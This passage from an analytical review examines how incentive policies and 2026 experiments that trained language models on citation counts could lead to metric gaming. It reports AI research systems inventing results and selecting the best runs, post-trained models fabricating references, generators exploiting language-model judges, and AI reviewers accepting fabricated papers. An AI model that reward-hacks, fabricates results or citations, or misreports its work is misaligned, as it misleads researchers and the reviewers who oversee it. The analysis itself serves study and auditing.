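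The thresholds allow a narrower comparison between candidates with almost the same record. Those who just missed the habilitation still had to raise their scores, while those who just passed had less need to. Nieddu and Pandolfi (2021) used these thresholds to study how promotion incentives affect productivity. The comparison is fair only if candidates could not push themselves over the threshold. Bunching just above it would suggest that some did, and the two groups would then differ in how willing they were to game the rule.

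Journals can also differ in their exposure to a policy. Powdthavee cites a study by Śpiewanowski and Talavera of a 2015 revision to a British ranking of business journals. Economists in the UK became less likely to publish in the journals it downgraded and shifted towards those it upgraded. This is good evidence that researchers pay attention to such lists, but it does not show whether their work got better or worse.

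### Announcement and payment

A policy has several possible starting dates. Suppose a government announces in 2030 that in 2033 it will pay for papers published in 2031 and 2032. Researchers can choose a different journal for their next paper within weeks, and those papers could start appearing in 2031. A study that uses 2033 as the start would therefore date the policy too late, a problem familiar from the dispute over Australia's start year. But a researcher who picks any year from 2030 to 2033 after seeing the data can probably find one in which the trend happens to change. It is safer to choose the date from the wording of the rule before seeing the data, then check that the trend was steady up to that date.

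Some Thai universities already paid by journal quartile before the 2019 reform, which merged the agencies responsible for universities and research. Powdthavee argues that the reform intensified existing pressure. The pandemic began a few months later, so the dates alone can't separate its effects from the reform's. If universities began paying in different years, as in China, comparing them would be a better test. Recurring deadlines, as in the UK, also help, because a coincidence is unlikely to happen in every cycle.

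### When the database changes

Suppose a government starts paying for indexed papers in the same year that a database adds 200 domestic journals. Each journal publishes 20 articles a year, all by domestic authors, and each article cites two domestic papers already in the database. Nobody has changed how they work, and the journals published the same number of articles with the same kind of references the year before.

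| | Year before | Policy year, all journals | Policy year, fixed set of journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National papers | 10,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| Citations from the same country | 15,000 | 23,000 | 15,000 |
| Citations from abroad | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Citations per paper | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Inwardness | 30% | 39.7% | 30% |

Changes in which journals a database covers can look like gaming caused by the policy. With all journals included, output rises by 40 per cent, citations per paper fall and inwardness rises by almost 10 points. All these changes disappear if the researcher counts only papers in, and citations from, the journals that the database covered in both years.

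The policy may even have led the journals to join the database, since editors have more reason to apply for indexing once indexed papers earn money. But counting only a fixed set of journals would miss authors who really do move to newly indexed weak journals, as Kazakh authors seem to have done. Back issues can help separate the two cases. If the 200 journals already published 4,000 articles a year before they entered the database, the rise in output is a change in coverage, but if they published 1,000 and grew afterwards, authors moved to them.

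Real databases can distort counts more than this. Mohasel Arjomandi found that open citation data include downloads from a biodiversity database, registered as publications with long reference lists. Counting them would have pushed the impact factor of *Zootaxa*, a taxonomy journal, above 600, and they would have supplied 99.8 per cent of the 2020 citations in that figure. Some publishers' reference lists are missing from the data, and seven journals that Clarivate had suppressed for self-citation appeared to have no self-citations.

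### Designs and what can mislead them

| Design | Main threats | National cases |
|---|---|---|
| One country before and after | Other reforms, more money, database growth | Norway's output to 2012; Denmark; Kazakhstan's doctoral rule, where the jump was unusually large and quick; Indonesia, where the rise began before the 2015 rule; South Africa, with no period before the subsidy |
| Exposed and unexposed institutions | Reforms that affected only the exposed group | Australian universities against CSIRO and hospitals; Russia's Project 5-100 universities |
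| Other countries for comparison | Different trends, hidden incentives, uneven indexing | Italy's inwardness; Thailand's bunching; Czech use of weak journals against Austria's; China's submissions to *Science* |
| Synthetic control | Few untreated countries, short earlier series | Possible for Italy, with only ten comparison countries |
| People who need the reward against those who do not | Career stage, rewards that reach both groups | Italian self-citation by academic rank |
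| Just above against just below a threshold | Candidates who push themselves over it | Italian habilitation |
| Recurring deadlines | Other events on the same cycle | UK publications and hiring before each assessment |
| Removal of the reward | Papers already in progress, rewards that universities keep paying | Australia after 2016; Norwegian universities against hospitals; China after the 2020 ban; Finland's downgraded journals |

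## Experiments with AI systems trained on citations

In 2026, three groups of researchers used citation counts to train language models. Two groups trained models to propose research ideas, and one trained a model to review papers.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach AI scientific taste, by which they mean the ability to recognise and propose research ideas that will still influence other work years later. They treat citations as the scientific community's verdict on a paper. The paper came out in March, and the figures below come from a later revision.

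### From citation counts to a reward

Training an idea generator on citations takes three steps.

1. The researchers collect published papers and turn each citation count into a label, such as "cited more than this other paper".
2. They train a reward model, a model whose score will later serve as another model's training target, to predict the label from the text alone.
3. They train a generator to write ideas that get a high score from the reward model.

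The third step uses reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the generator so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely.

Tong and colleagues drew their labels from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a public archive of preprints. They formed 720,341 pairs, each with two papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the papers' citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30 per cent of the higher count. For example, a pair with 20 and 12 citations qualified, but one with 100 and 75 did not. Physics papers made up 83 per cent of the pairs. The reward model, Scientific Judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning and picks a paper. During training it earned 1 for picking the more-cited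 paper and 0 for picking the other.

Their generator, Scientific Thinker, reads the abstract of a highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. It writes eight proposals, the judge compares each with every other, and the reward for proposal $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of proposals, and $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if proposal $i$ beats proposal $j$ and 0 otherwise. A proposal that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. Because the reward is relative, the best of eight poor proposals gets the same reward as the best of eight good ones.

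Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used about 100,000 papers from computer science and neighbouring fields. They had a language model extract the research goal and the proposed idea from each paper, leaving out its results. They then divided the paper's citations by its age in years and sorted it into one of five classes, from at most 0.32 citations a year to 40 or more. Their reward model predicts the class $\hat{y}$, numbered 0 to 4, and the generator's reward is

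$$r = \frac{\hat{y}}{4} \times 5$$

An idea can earn 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5. The researchers trained the reward model on half of the papers and the generator on the other half, so that the generator could not benefit from papers the reward model had memorised.

ReviewGuard has no separate reward model. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to write reviews like those of human referees at AI conferences, then rewarded it according to how well its rating matched the paper's actual citation count. For a rating $r$ between 1 and 10 and a count of $c$ citations, the reward is

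$$R = 10 - 1.8\left|\,r - \min\left(10, \frac{c}{5}\right)\right| + 4 \cdot [\,c > 150 \text{ and } r \geq 7\,]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The final reward can't go below 1 or above 14.

| Citations | Reward for rating 4 | Reward for rating 7 | Reward for rating 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 500 | 1 | 8.6 | 14 |

A paper's target rating reaches the maximum of 10 at 50 citations, and nothing changes between 50 and 150. Above 150, the bonus means that rating a paper below 7 is penalized much more heavily. Rasool and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by judgement. The 50-citation threshold is the same for crowded and quiet areas of AI.

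### How well the models predict citations

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs of papers, showing it each pair twice with the papers in opposite order. A pair counted as correct only if the judge was right both times, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

Tong and colleagues trained their larger judge from Qwen3, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters, raising its score from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a commercial model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent. The trained judge's lead was only 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to say which model is better, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science. The 13-point gain over the untrained Qwen3 is a much firmer result. All these scores come from fairly easy pairs, in which the papers' citation counts differed by at least 32 and the lower count was no more than half the higher.

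Kale and colleagues' reward model picked the right class for 48.0 per cent of test papers, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5. Always choosing the most common class would have scored about 21 per cent. GPT-5 had not trained on labelled examples, so it may have lost points by misjudging the boundaries between classes. Ranking the papers avoids most of this problem, and the reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the true order, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.

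Rasool and colleagues focused on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, ReviewGuard's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.681 for the version trained only to imitate reviews and 0.492 for the human referees. On all 2,365 such papers, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.612.

The comparison with human referees is somewhat unfair, since conferences ask referees whether a paper is sound and worth presenting, not how often people will cite it. Rasool and colleagues also report that ReviewGuard gave 10.2 per cent of the highly cited rejects a rating of 7 or more, while referees did so for 1.8 per cent. But ReviewGuard rated the 1,000 papers almost a full point higher than the referees on average, and adding a point to every referee rating would also put more papers at 7 or above. A better comparison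 takes the same number of top-ranked papers from each list. ReviewGuard's top 40 per cent received a share of all the citations about 13.6 percentage points larger than the referees' top 40 per cent. Even so, a cut-off of 7 on ReviewGuard's ratings would have left about nine in ten of the highly cited rejects rejected.

ReviewGuard's lead over other AI models is doubtful. Rasool and colleagues compared the models on the 1,000 most cited accepted papers and reported a correlation of 0.776 for ReviewGuard, just ahead of 0.748 for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. Elsewhere they report a correlation of 0.427 for ReviewGuard on the same papers. They also state in their appendix that they trained ReviewGuard on the accepted papers.

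The researchers trained the model with and without the citation reward, a comparison that no national study can run. On a separate set of papers, the correlation was 0.461 with the reward and 0.279 without it. This is good evidence that the reward caused the improvement, even if the size of the correlation would differ on other papers.

### What was controlled

| | Tong and colleagues | Kale and colleagues | Rasool and colleagues |
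|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Same narrow category in each pair | Computer science and neighbouring fields; one scale for all | AI papers; one scale for all |
| Year | Similar dates in each pair | Citations divided by age | Unclear: a two-year window in one place, one to seven years of citations in another |
| Author and institution | Matched in one test | Not matched | Not matched |
| Topic | Matched in one test | Not matched in the labels | Not matched |
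| Self-citation and domestic citation | Not removed | Not removed | Not removed |
| Whether the research holds up | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Tong and colleagues did the most to rule out the possibility that the trained judges had learned only which professors or broad subjects attract citations. One test used 541 pairs of papers, with each pair sharing a computer science professor as an author and coming out in the same quarter. Another used 245 pairs matched by topic with a text-similarity score. The trained judges still beat their untrained versions by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

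Some of what the models learned is about fame and fashion. The judge never sees authors' names, but an abstract can reveal who wrote it. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a tool for extracting information from documents. It gave as reasons the report's "brand power" and the attention that Google's releases attract. In another, it chose a paper on training large language models over a formal proof of correctness, reasoning that the first subject was more popular. Both choices were correct because the label records citations, which famous companies and popular subjects do attract.

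Kale and colleagues criticise Tong's method, arguing that the judge can rely on surface cues, such as a popular topic or the way an abstract words its results, because the two papers in a training pair usually address different problems. Their own method separates the goal from the idea and drops the results, which should reduce the cues from wording but doesn't remove the advantage of a popular topic. A simple statistical model using only word frequencies in the research goal chose the right class 34.5 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-5 did with both goal and idea. So the label depends to a fair extent on the choice of problem.

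A language model's training data may also include discussion of a famous paper whose citations it is later asked to predict. Tong and colleagues checked for this with 194 pairs of papers that came out after the release of Qwen3. Training raised the larger judge's score on these from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent, about as much as on the main test. Rasool and colleagues kept their test papers out of their own training data, but the model they started from dates from 2024. Their best example of a rescued paper, the AI benchmark MMBench, was submitted to a 2024 conference with a 2023 deadline, so it may already have been in that model's training data.

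None of the groups describes removing self-citations, though Rasool and colleagues list them among the weaknesses of citation data. Self-citations could reverse a label in Tong's training data. Suppose paper A has 20 citations, 12 of them from its own authors, and paper B has 12, all from other people. The pair passes the filter and A is labeled the better paper, although B has more citations from outsiders, 12 against 8. Matching the two papers by author doesn't solve this, because a professor may have built on one of her papers for five years, citing it each time. Domestic citations could reverse labels in the same way, and nobody has measured how many of the 720,341 labels would change if either kind were removed.

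### Ideas that nobody tested

Scientific Thinker's proposals beat those of its untrained version in 163 of 200 comparisons (81.5 per cent). On seed papers published after the training period, they won 83.0 per cent. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided the winners by majority vote.

Tong and colleagues also trained the generator with a judge that had never learned from citations. The resulting proposals beat the untrained version's in 73.0 per cent of comparisons, and in 70.5 per cent for the later papers. Measured against the 50 per cent expected from two equally good generators, between 60 and 75 per cent of the improvement came without any citation training. The citation data helped, but much of the gain came from rewarding the generator for proposals that an ordinary language model predicts will be cited.

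Scientific Thinker won an average of 54.2 per cent of contests against proposals from the three commercial-scale models, up from 30.3 per cent before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro. The same three models judged these contests, so each voted on contests that included its own proposals.

Kale and colleagues instead showed each of three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) a research goal, the real paper's idea and the generated idea, and asked whether the generated idea was impactful by comparison. The table gives the percentage of the 7,472 goals for which the generated idea passed.

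| Evaluator | Untrained | Trained to imitate real papers | Trained on the citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 27.3 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| Majority vote | 30.7 | 26.6 | 51.7 |

All three evaluators passed many more ideas after the citation training, and the proportional gain was largest with GPT-5.1, the strictest. This is solid evidence that the training increased the share of ideas that language models judge impactful. The share itself is uncertain, because it is either a fifth or four fifths depending on which model does the scoring.

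They also report a score that multiplies each pass by the real paper's class plus one, so that a success against a highly cited paper counts for more. The published values can't be right under this definition. With 3,860 passes by majority vote, the formula gives at least 0.93 even if every pass came from the least cited classes, but the reported score is 0.763. The simple percentages don't have this problem.

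In both studies, a language model trained the generator and other language models evaluated it. Goodhart's law would apply here, because a generator can learn to write whatever such models score highly without having better ideas. Using different models for training and evaluation reduces this risk only if they have different weaknesses, and models trained on similar text probably share some. Tong and colleagues note that their three evaluators, voting together, picked the more cited paper in 84.4 per cent of test pairs. But real papers with large citation gaps, like those in the test, are easier to tell apart than two proposals that start from the same abstract.

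The judge learned from papers describing work that people had done, but the proposals it later scored were abstracts for work that nobody had done. One of Scientific Thinker's abstracts describes MarketFlow, a system that adapts to live financial markets, and claims that it made fewer reasoning errors than existing models on a new benchmark. Neither the system nor the benchmark existed. Citation training didn't cause this, since the untrained version also reported invented results. Both versions were following an instruction to write an abstract as if for a typical academic paper.

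Kale and colleagues left results out of their training texts, but invented results still appeared in the generated ideas. In their example about detecting fake faces, the citation-trained generator's idea included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, while the untrained generator's idea for the same goal did not. The evaluators' stated reasons for choosing the trained version were its specific modules and two-stage training, which are easy to describe but would take weeks to test.

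Neither group ran any of the proposed experiments or asked human experts to rate the ideas in these comparisons. Tong and colleagues suggest that future work should run some of the experiments. A useful test would have researchers carry out proposals from both the trained and untrained generators for the same seed papers, without knowing which generator produced which. Even a few dozen pairs would give better evidence about the ideas than another panel of language models, without the years of waiting for real citations to accumulate.

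## Which gaming patterns such AI systems would be likely to reproduce

None of the three groups tested whether its model had learned the gaming habits of the researchers behind the citation data. The likely answer differs between the six gaming moves, so it helps to ask of each move whether the system can make it, whether making it raises the system's reward, whether it appears in the training data, and whether any check penalises it.

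The gaming patterns an AI system is likely to reproduce depend on which of two kinds it is. The first kind only proposes ideas, like the generators that Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues trained, and its reward depends on predicted citations. The second kind writes papers and submits them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes research systems that already combine idea generation, coding, experiments and writing in one workflow. The citation experiments did not include a system of the second kind, so its reward is assumed here to be one point for each accepted paper. A person who runs such a system a hundred times and keeps the settings that got papers accepted is optimizing for the same reward, even if nobody trains the model on it.

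A verdict is "observed" if a study found the behaviour in an AI system of that kind, "inferred" if it follows from what the system can do and what its reward measures, and "unsupported" otherwise. The studies did not test for most of the moves, so "unsupported" does not mean that a study looked for the behaviour and found nothing.

### Following fast topics

Choosing a popular topic needs only text, so both kinds of system can do it, and the reward favours it. Tong and colleagues' judge sometimes chose a paper because its subject was popular, and the words in a research goal alone predicted Kale and colleagues' citation classes fairly well. Citation training also made Tong's larger judge better at picking the paper with more online attention, from 78.1 to 86.3 per cent on 599 pairs. But the judge also got better at picking the paper that conference referees had rated higher, from 76.8 to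 88.5 per cent, so it learned more than which topics were popular.

Whether the generators favor fashionable topics is less clear. Tong's generator starts from a highly cited paper and Kale's from a fixed research goal, so the experimenters largely chose the topics. Neither group compared the topics its generator proposed before and after training. The preference has therefore been observed in the reward model but only inferred for the generated ideas.

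The largest study of whether AI narrows research is about human scientists who use it. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They mapped the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured the diameter of the region that a sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

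Scientists who used AI also received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, so a reward based on citations would tend to favour work that covers less ground. But Hao and colleagues found that scientists adopted AI mainly in topics that offered a lot of data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to adoption. The scientists therefore seem to have chosen topics for their data rather than for quick citations. Most of the AI-assisted papers used older machine learning methods, not language models.

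*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on novelty and on both short-term and long-term citations, though the result depended on how researchers used it. Higher novelty is compatible with a narrower range of topics, since many papers may each combine ideas in a new way while studying the same few data-rich problems.

Language models also favour work that is already highly cited. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models that generated reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers, recent papers and prestigious journals. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked the references that ten models supplied and found median citation counts between 359 and 1,132 for the real ones, against 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. That comparison exaggerates the bias, because well-cited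 papers appear more often in human reference lists too. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) made a fairer comparison, between references that models and humans chose for the same type of citation, and found that the models' choices had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations.

Several systems could also converge on the same work without copying each other. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies 120 requests for a short review or position piece. Each request came with 30 papers drawn at random from a fixed set of 120 on one machine learning technique, and the model could cite at most ten. The models were shown real titles and abstracts, but the author names were invented and citation counts were left out. The twelve most popular papers got between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent of each model's citations, compared with 15.6 per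 cent under random choice. Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers, and the best mixture of the eleven still kept 55 per cent of the excess over random choice.

Eight human experts showed no such shared preference on 53 of the requests, but one person completed 41 of these, and careless choices would produce the same result. The experiment also left out both obscure and famous papers, so it is evidence of a shared preference but not of a preference for famous papers.

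### Moves that need a published paper

**Splitting.** A system that only proposes ideas gains nothing by splitting a project, because each proposal is scored separately and a fragment would probably score lower than the whole. Splitting does raise the reward if the system earns a point per accepted paper. In the earlier example, with 80 hours of research and 10 hours of writing per paper, splitting the project into four papers tripled the points per hour. If AI cuts the writing to 1 hour per paper and the research still takes 80, four papers take 84 hours and one takes 81, so splitting almost quadruples the points per hour. The quality weight needed to remove the gain from splitting, however many fragments there are, rises from 9 to 81.

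If AI cuts the research to 1 hour as well, splitting into four raises points per hour by only 60 per cent, and a weight of 2 is enough. The gain from splitting is therefore largest where AI writes quickly but experiments stay slow, as in much of laboratory biology.

A system that earns the same reward for a paper in any journal could learn by trial and error to submit to journals that accept everything. If nine journals reject its papers and a tenth accepts them, training makes it more likely to choose the tenth. The operator would have to pay the publication fee, and a rule that counts only approved journals would limit the gain to the extent that the approved list excludes journals with low standards.

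**Citation exchange.** To reproduce this pattern, an AI system would need published papers to cite and a reward that counts citations. A reward of one point per accepted paper does not count them. If the reward did count citations, the system could raise it by citing its own earlier papers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward exploits by what the model exploits, from surface features of the text up to the environment that produces the score. Self-citation would belong at the top of that scale, because the system would be changing the records that determine its reward.

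There is a little evidence against spontaneous citation clubs. Alemohammad and colleagues repeated their exercise for eleven more rounds with eight of the models, adding the models' papers to the pool each time. By the last round, the 120 human papers made up 8.3 per cent of the pool. Their share of the citations had fallen to 15.6 per cent, still nearly twice what random choice would give. So the models did not cite machine-written papers disproportionately, at least when nobody rewarded them for citations.

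An AI system can add names to an author list, but this doesn't earn more points when each paper is worth one point regardless of how many authors it has. Cash bonuses, part-time contracts and affiliation deals need a legal person who can sign an agreement and receive money. The people who run the system can do all this with the papers it writes, but then they are the ones gaming the metrics.

An AI system can run an experiment many times and report only the best run, and rewarding it for acceptances would encourage this. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of two research systems that found results selected after the fact, a practice often hard to detect from the finished manuscript. A program cannot hire researchers before a census date, and it would have reason to rush work before a deadline only if its reward depended on one.

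| Move | Visible in titles and abstracts? | Proposes ideas only | Writes and submits, one point per acceptance | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Barely | Unsupported: no gain from more proposals | Inferred | Comparison of data and text between papers |
| Easier journals | No | Unsupported: no journal to choose | Inferred | Approved journal lists |
| Citation exchange | No | Unsupported as an action; possible through the labels | Unsupported; inferred if the reward counts citations | Removal of self-citations from the count |
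| Arranging credit | No | Unsupported: no authors | Unsupported: no gain, and deals need a legal person | Contribution statements |
| Selecting and timing | No | Unsupported | Selecting results observed; timing unsupported | Records of every run |
| Following fast topics | Yes | Observed in the reward model; inferred for the ideas | Inferred | None, since it breaks no rule |

The second column matters because Tong's judge was trained only on titles, abstracts and dates, which do not show whether a journal was easy to publish in or an author list was padded. The underlying language models have probably trained on full papers and on advice about how to get published, so their training data may still include these habits.

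### Gamed citations in the labels

An AI system that publishes nothing can still inherit the effects of citation exchange, because domestic citations, like self-citations, can reverse a label.

Suppose paper A has 45 citations, 5 of them from its own country, and paper B has 55, of which 30 are domestic. Raw counts favour B. Without the domestic citations, A leads by 40 to 25. The three groups' rules treat this pair differently:

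| Labelling rule | Raw counts | Without domestic citations |
|---|---|---|
| Tong: gap of at least 8 citations and 30 per cent | Pair dropped (gap of 10, or 18 per cent) | Pair kept, A preferred (gap of 15, or 37.5 per cent) |
| Kale: citations per year, both papers four years old | A 11.25, B 13.75; same class | A 10, B 6.25; same class |
| ReviewGuard: target rating out of 10 | A 9, B 10 | A 8, B 5 |

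Only ReviewGuard's rule rewards the model for rating B higher. Tong's filter discards the pair, which avoids a wrong label but also loses a correct one. However, just ten more domestic citations would bring B to 65 and the gap to 31 per cent, and the pair would then enter the training data with B labelled as the better paper.

Most differences in citation rate don't change a paper's class in Kale's scheme, but near a boundary a single citation can. A three-year-old paper with 44 citations falls just short of the 15 a year needed for the next class. One more citation, from anyone, would move it up, and the reward for an idea that the model places in that higher class is 3.75 instead of 2.5.

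Some of the gaming documented in national studies is too small to reverse many of Tong's labels. In a pair that passes the filter, the lower count is at most 70 per cent of the higher one, so the label reverses only if more than 30 per cent of the leading paper's citations are removed. Italy's excess was between 4 and 7 of every 100 citations. That could not reverse any label if it were spread evenly across papers, but it could if a citation club concentrated it on a few.

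On one estimate, China's home bias is large enough to reverse the order of two papers ranked by citations. A Chinese paper with 100 citations and an American one with 70 only just qualify as a pair. If both have their country's average excess of home citations, as Qiu and colleagues first estimated it, subtracting that excess leaves about 58 and 59, which puts the American paper ahead. With their lower estimate for China, of about 30 points, the Chinese paper stays ahead. Much of the excess may be legitimate, so neither calculation measures gaming.

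Wrong labels distort the reward only if the inflated papers share something that the model can detect in the text. Otherwise the errors are noise, and the model predicts less accurately. If the inflated papers cluster in subjects that one country's researchers favour, for example, the model learns to prefer those subjects. *Who Gets Cited?* gives some reason to expect a weak effect, because the earlier experiments it summarises found country bias less pronounced in models' reference lists than in real ones, or even slightly corrected. However, those models had not trained on citation labels.

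### Results and references that do not exist

AI systems also claim results for experiments nobody has run, which the country studies did not show evaluation rules causing in people. For example, Kale and colleagues' citation-trained generator claimed state-of-the-art results for an untested idea about fake faces. Its instructions prohibited benchmarks and performance claims, and "state-of-the-art" was on the list of banned terms. Given the same goal, the version trained only to imitate real papers made the milder claim that its framework showed a comprehensive improvement.

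This is one sample among five printed comparisons, so it can't establish that the citation reward caused the claim. The reward did not penalise the claim, because the reward model predicts only a citation class, and the GPT evaluators were not instructed to check ideas for invented results. Counting the banned words in the thousands of test ideas from each of the three versions of the generator would show whether the reward makes such claims more common.

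Systems that write whole papers also produce false results. Liu and colleagues report that in a 2025 evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist, coding errors caused five of twelve proposed experiments to fail, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Incompetence would explain these failures as well as incentives would.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the role of incentives more directly, though in general-purpose models that had not been trained on citation counts. He registered his predictions before querying any model, then asked 900 questions of twelve versions of openly available models. The versions covered successive stages of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source.

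Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the original ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so the request for sources itself mattered. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, without information on whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

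Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive was strongest, but the test found no such effect with twelve versions or with fifteen. With twelve, it had a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he predicted. His verdict on whether the reward causes fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that simply follows instructions would also supply references when asked. An experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

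Fabricated references are also a poor way to game citation counts, because a reference to a nonexistent paper adds to nobody's count. They make an answer look well sourced, which helps only if the reader does not check them.

### When reviewers adapt as well

Whether a check penalises a move depends on reviewers, who may use AI too. In Liu and colleagues' model, authors choose between exploratory research and acceptance-oriented research, which they design around what reviewers reward. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signs of merit. When a share $y$ of reviews are proxy assessments, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is

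$$D(y) = (c_T - c_A) + B\left[(1-y)\,\Delta_C + y\,\Delta_M\right]$$

Here $c_T$ and $c_A$ are the costs of exploratory and acceptance-oriented work, and $B$ is the value of an acceptance. $\Delta_C$ and $\Delta_M$ are how much more likely acceptance-oriented work is to be accepted under careful and proxy assessment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an acceptance is worth 10 units of effort, exploratory work takes 3 units and acceptance-oriented work takes 2. Careful reviewers accept acceptance-oriented work 20 percentage points less often than exploratory work, and reviewers who rely on proxies accept it 30 points more often. Acceptance-oriented work then has the higher expected net return once more than a fifth of reviews rely on proxies. If AI cuts the effort it takes to 1.5 units, the threshold falls to a tenth. If the effort falls below 1 unit, acceptance-oriented work has the higher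 return even if every reviewer is careful.

If acceptance-oriented papers add to reviewers' workload, proxy assessment saves reviewers more time, which gives them more reason to use it. Under some conditions the model has two stable states, one with exploratory research and careful review and one with neither, and a community's starting point determines which it reaches. Careful audits and rewards for reviewers can reverse the bad state, and temporary support can be enough if it moves the community far enough. Liu and colleagues used illustrative inputs and do not offer the model as a forecast. Human authors could produce the same cycle, but in the model acceptance-oriented work takes less effort with AI and adjustment is faster.

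You et al. model how much checking reviewers can do. Reviewers verify every claim if they have the capacity, and otherwise a share equal to capacity divided by demand. If a community has just enough capacity to check every claim and AI doubles the number of claims, it can check only half. If errors in proxy judgements vary as much as the true differences between papers, this lowers the correlation between scores and true value only from 1 to 0.89. Scores can therefore look reliable after authors have lost much of their reason to work carefully.

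Some checks already look weak. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers, sometimes after flagging integrity concerns.

### Reasons to expect less gaming

An AI system cannot win a salary, promotion or habilitation, which were the rewards for gaming in Italy and China, and a generator that nobody continues to train gains nothing from a high score. A system in training could still learn to game metrics without seeking such rewards. Smaldino and McElreath's simulated labs became careless just by copying the most published ones, and reinforcement learning works in much the same way, since it makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The people who run the system also have careers, and Kale and colleagues warn that others could use such models to game academic incentives.

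A stronger counter-argument is that researchers can correct the labels by subtracting self-citations, or domestic citations above an expected level, and then retrain the model, whereas Italy could not rerun a decade of careers under different rules. The correction also removes citations from colleagues who used the work, and it would miss citation clubs that cross borders. Still, comparing generators trained on the raw and the corrected labels would measure the inherited effect directly.

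Auditing AI systems is also cheaper than auditing universities. The operator can keep a record of every run, which a laboratory rarely does. Liu and colleagues cite a constructed test in which auditors classified 53.7 per cent of cases correctly from the manuscripts alone and 81.5 per cent when they also had the records of the work. Kale and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 full papers with a small commercial model would cost about 75 dollars, so screening every output for invented results would cost little. But automatic checks make mistakes. The language model that Naboulsi used to look up references sometimes failed to confirm real ones, which made fabrication look more common than it was.

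Audits of this kind would not catch a system that favors fashionable topics, because no single proposal on such a topic is suspicious. To detect this, researchers would have to let the trained and untrained generators choose their own topics, collect a few thousand proposals from each, and compare the range of topics.
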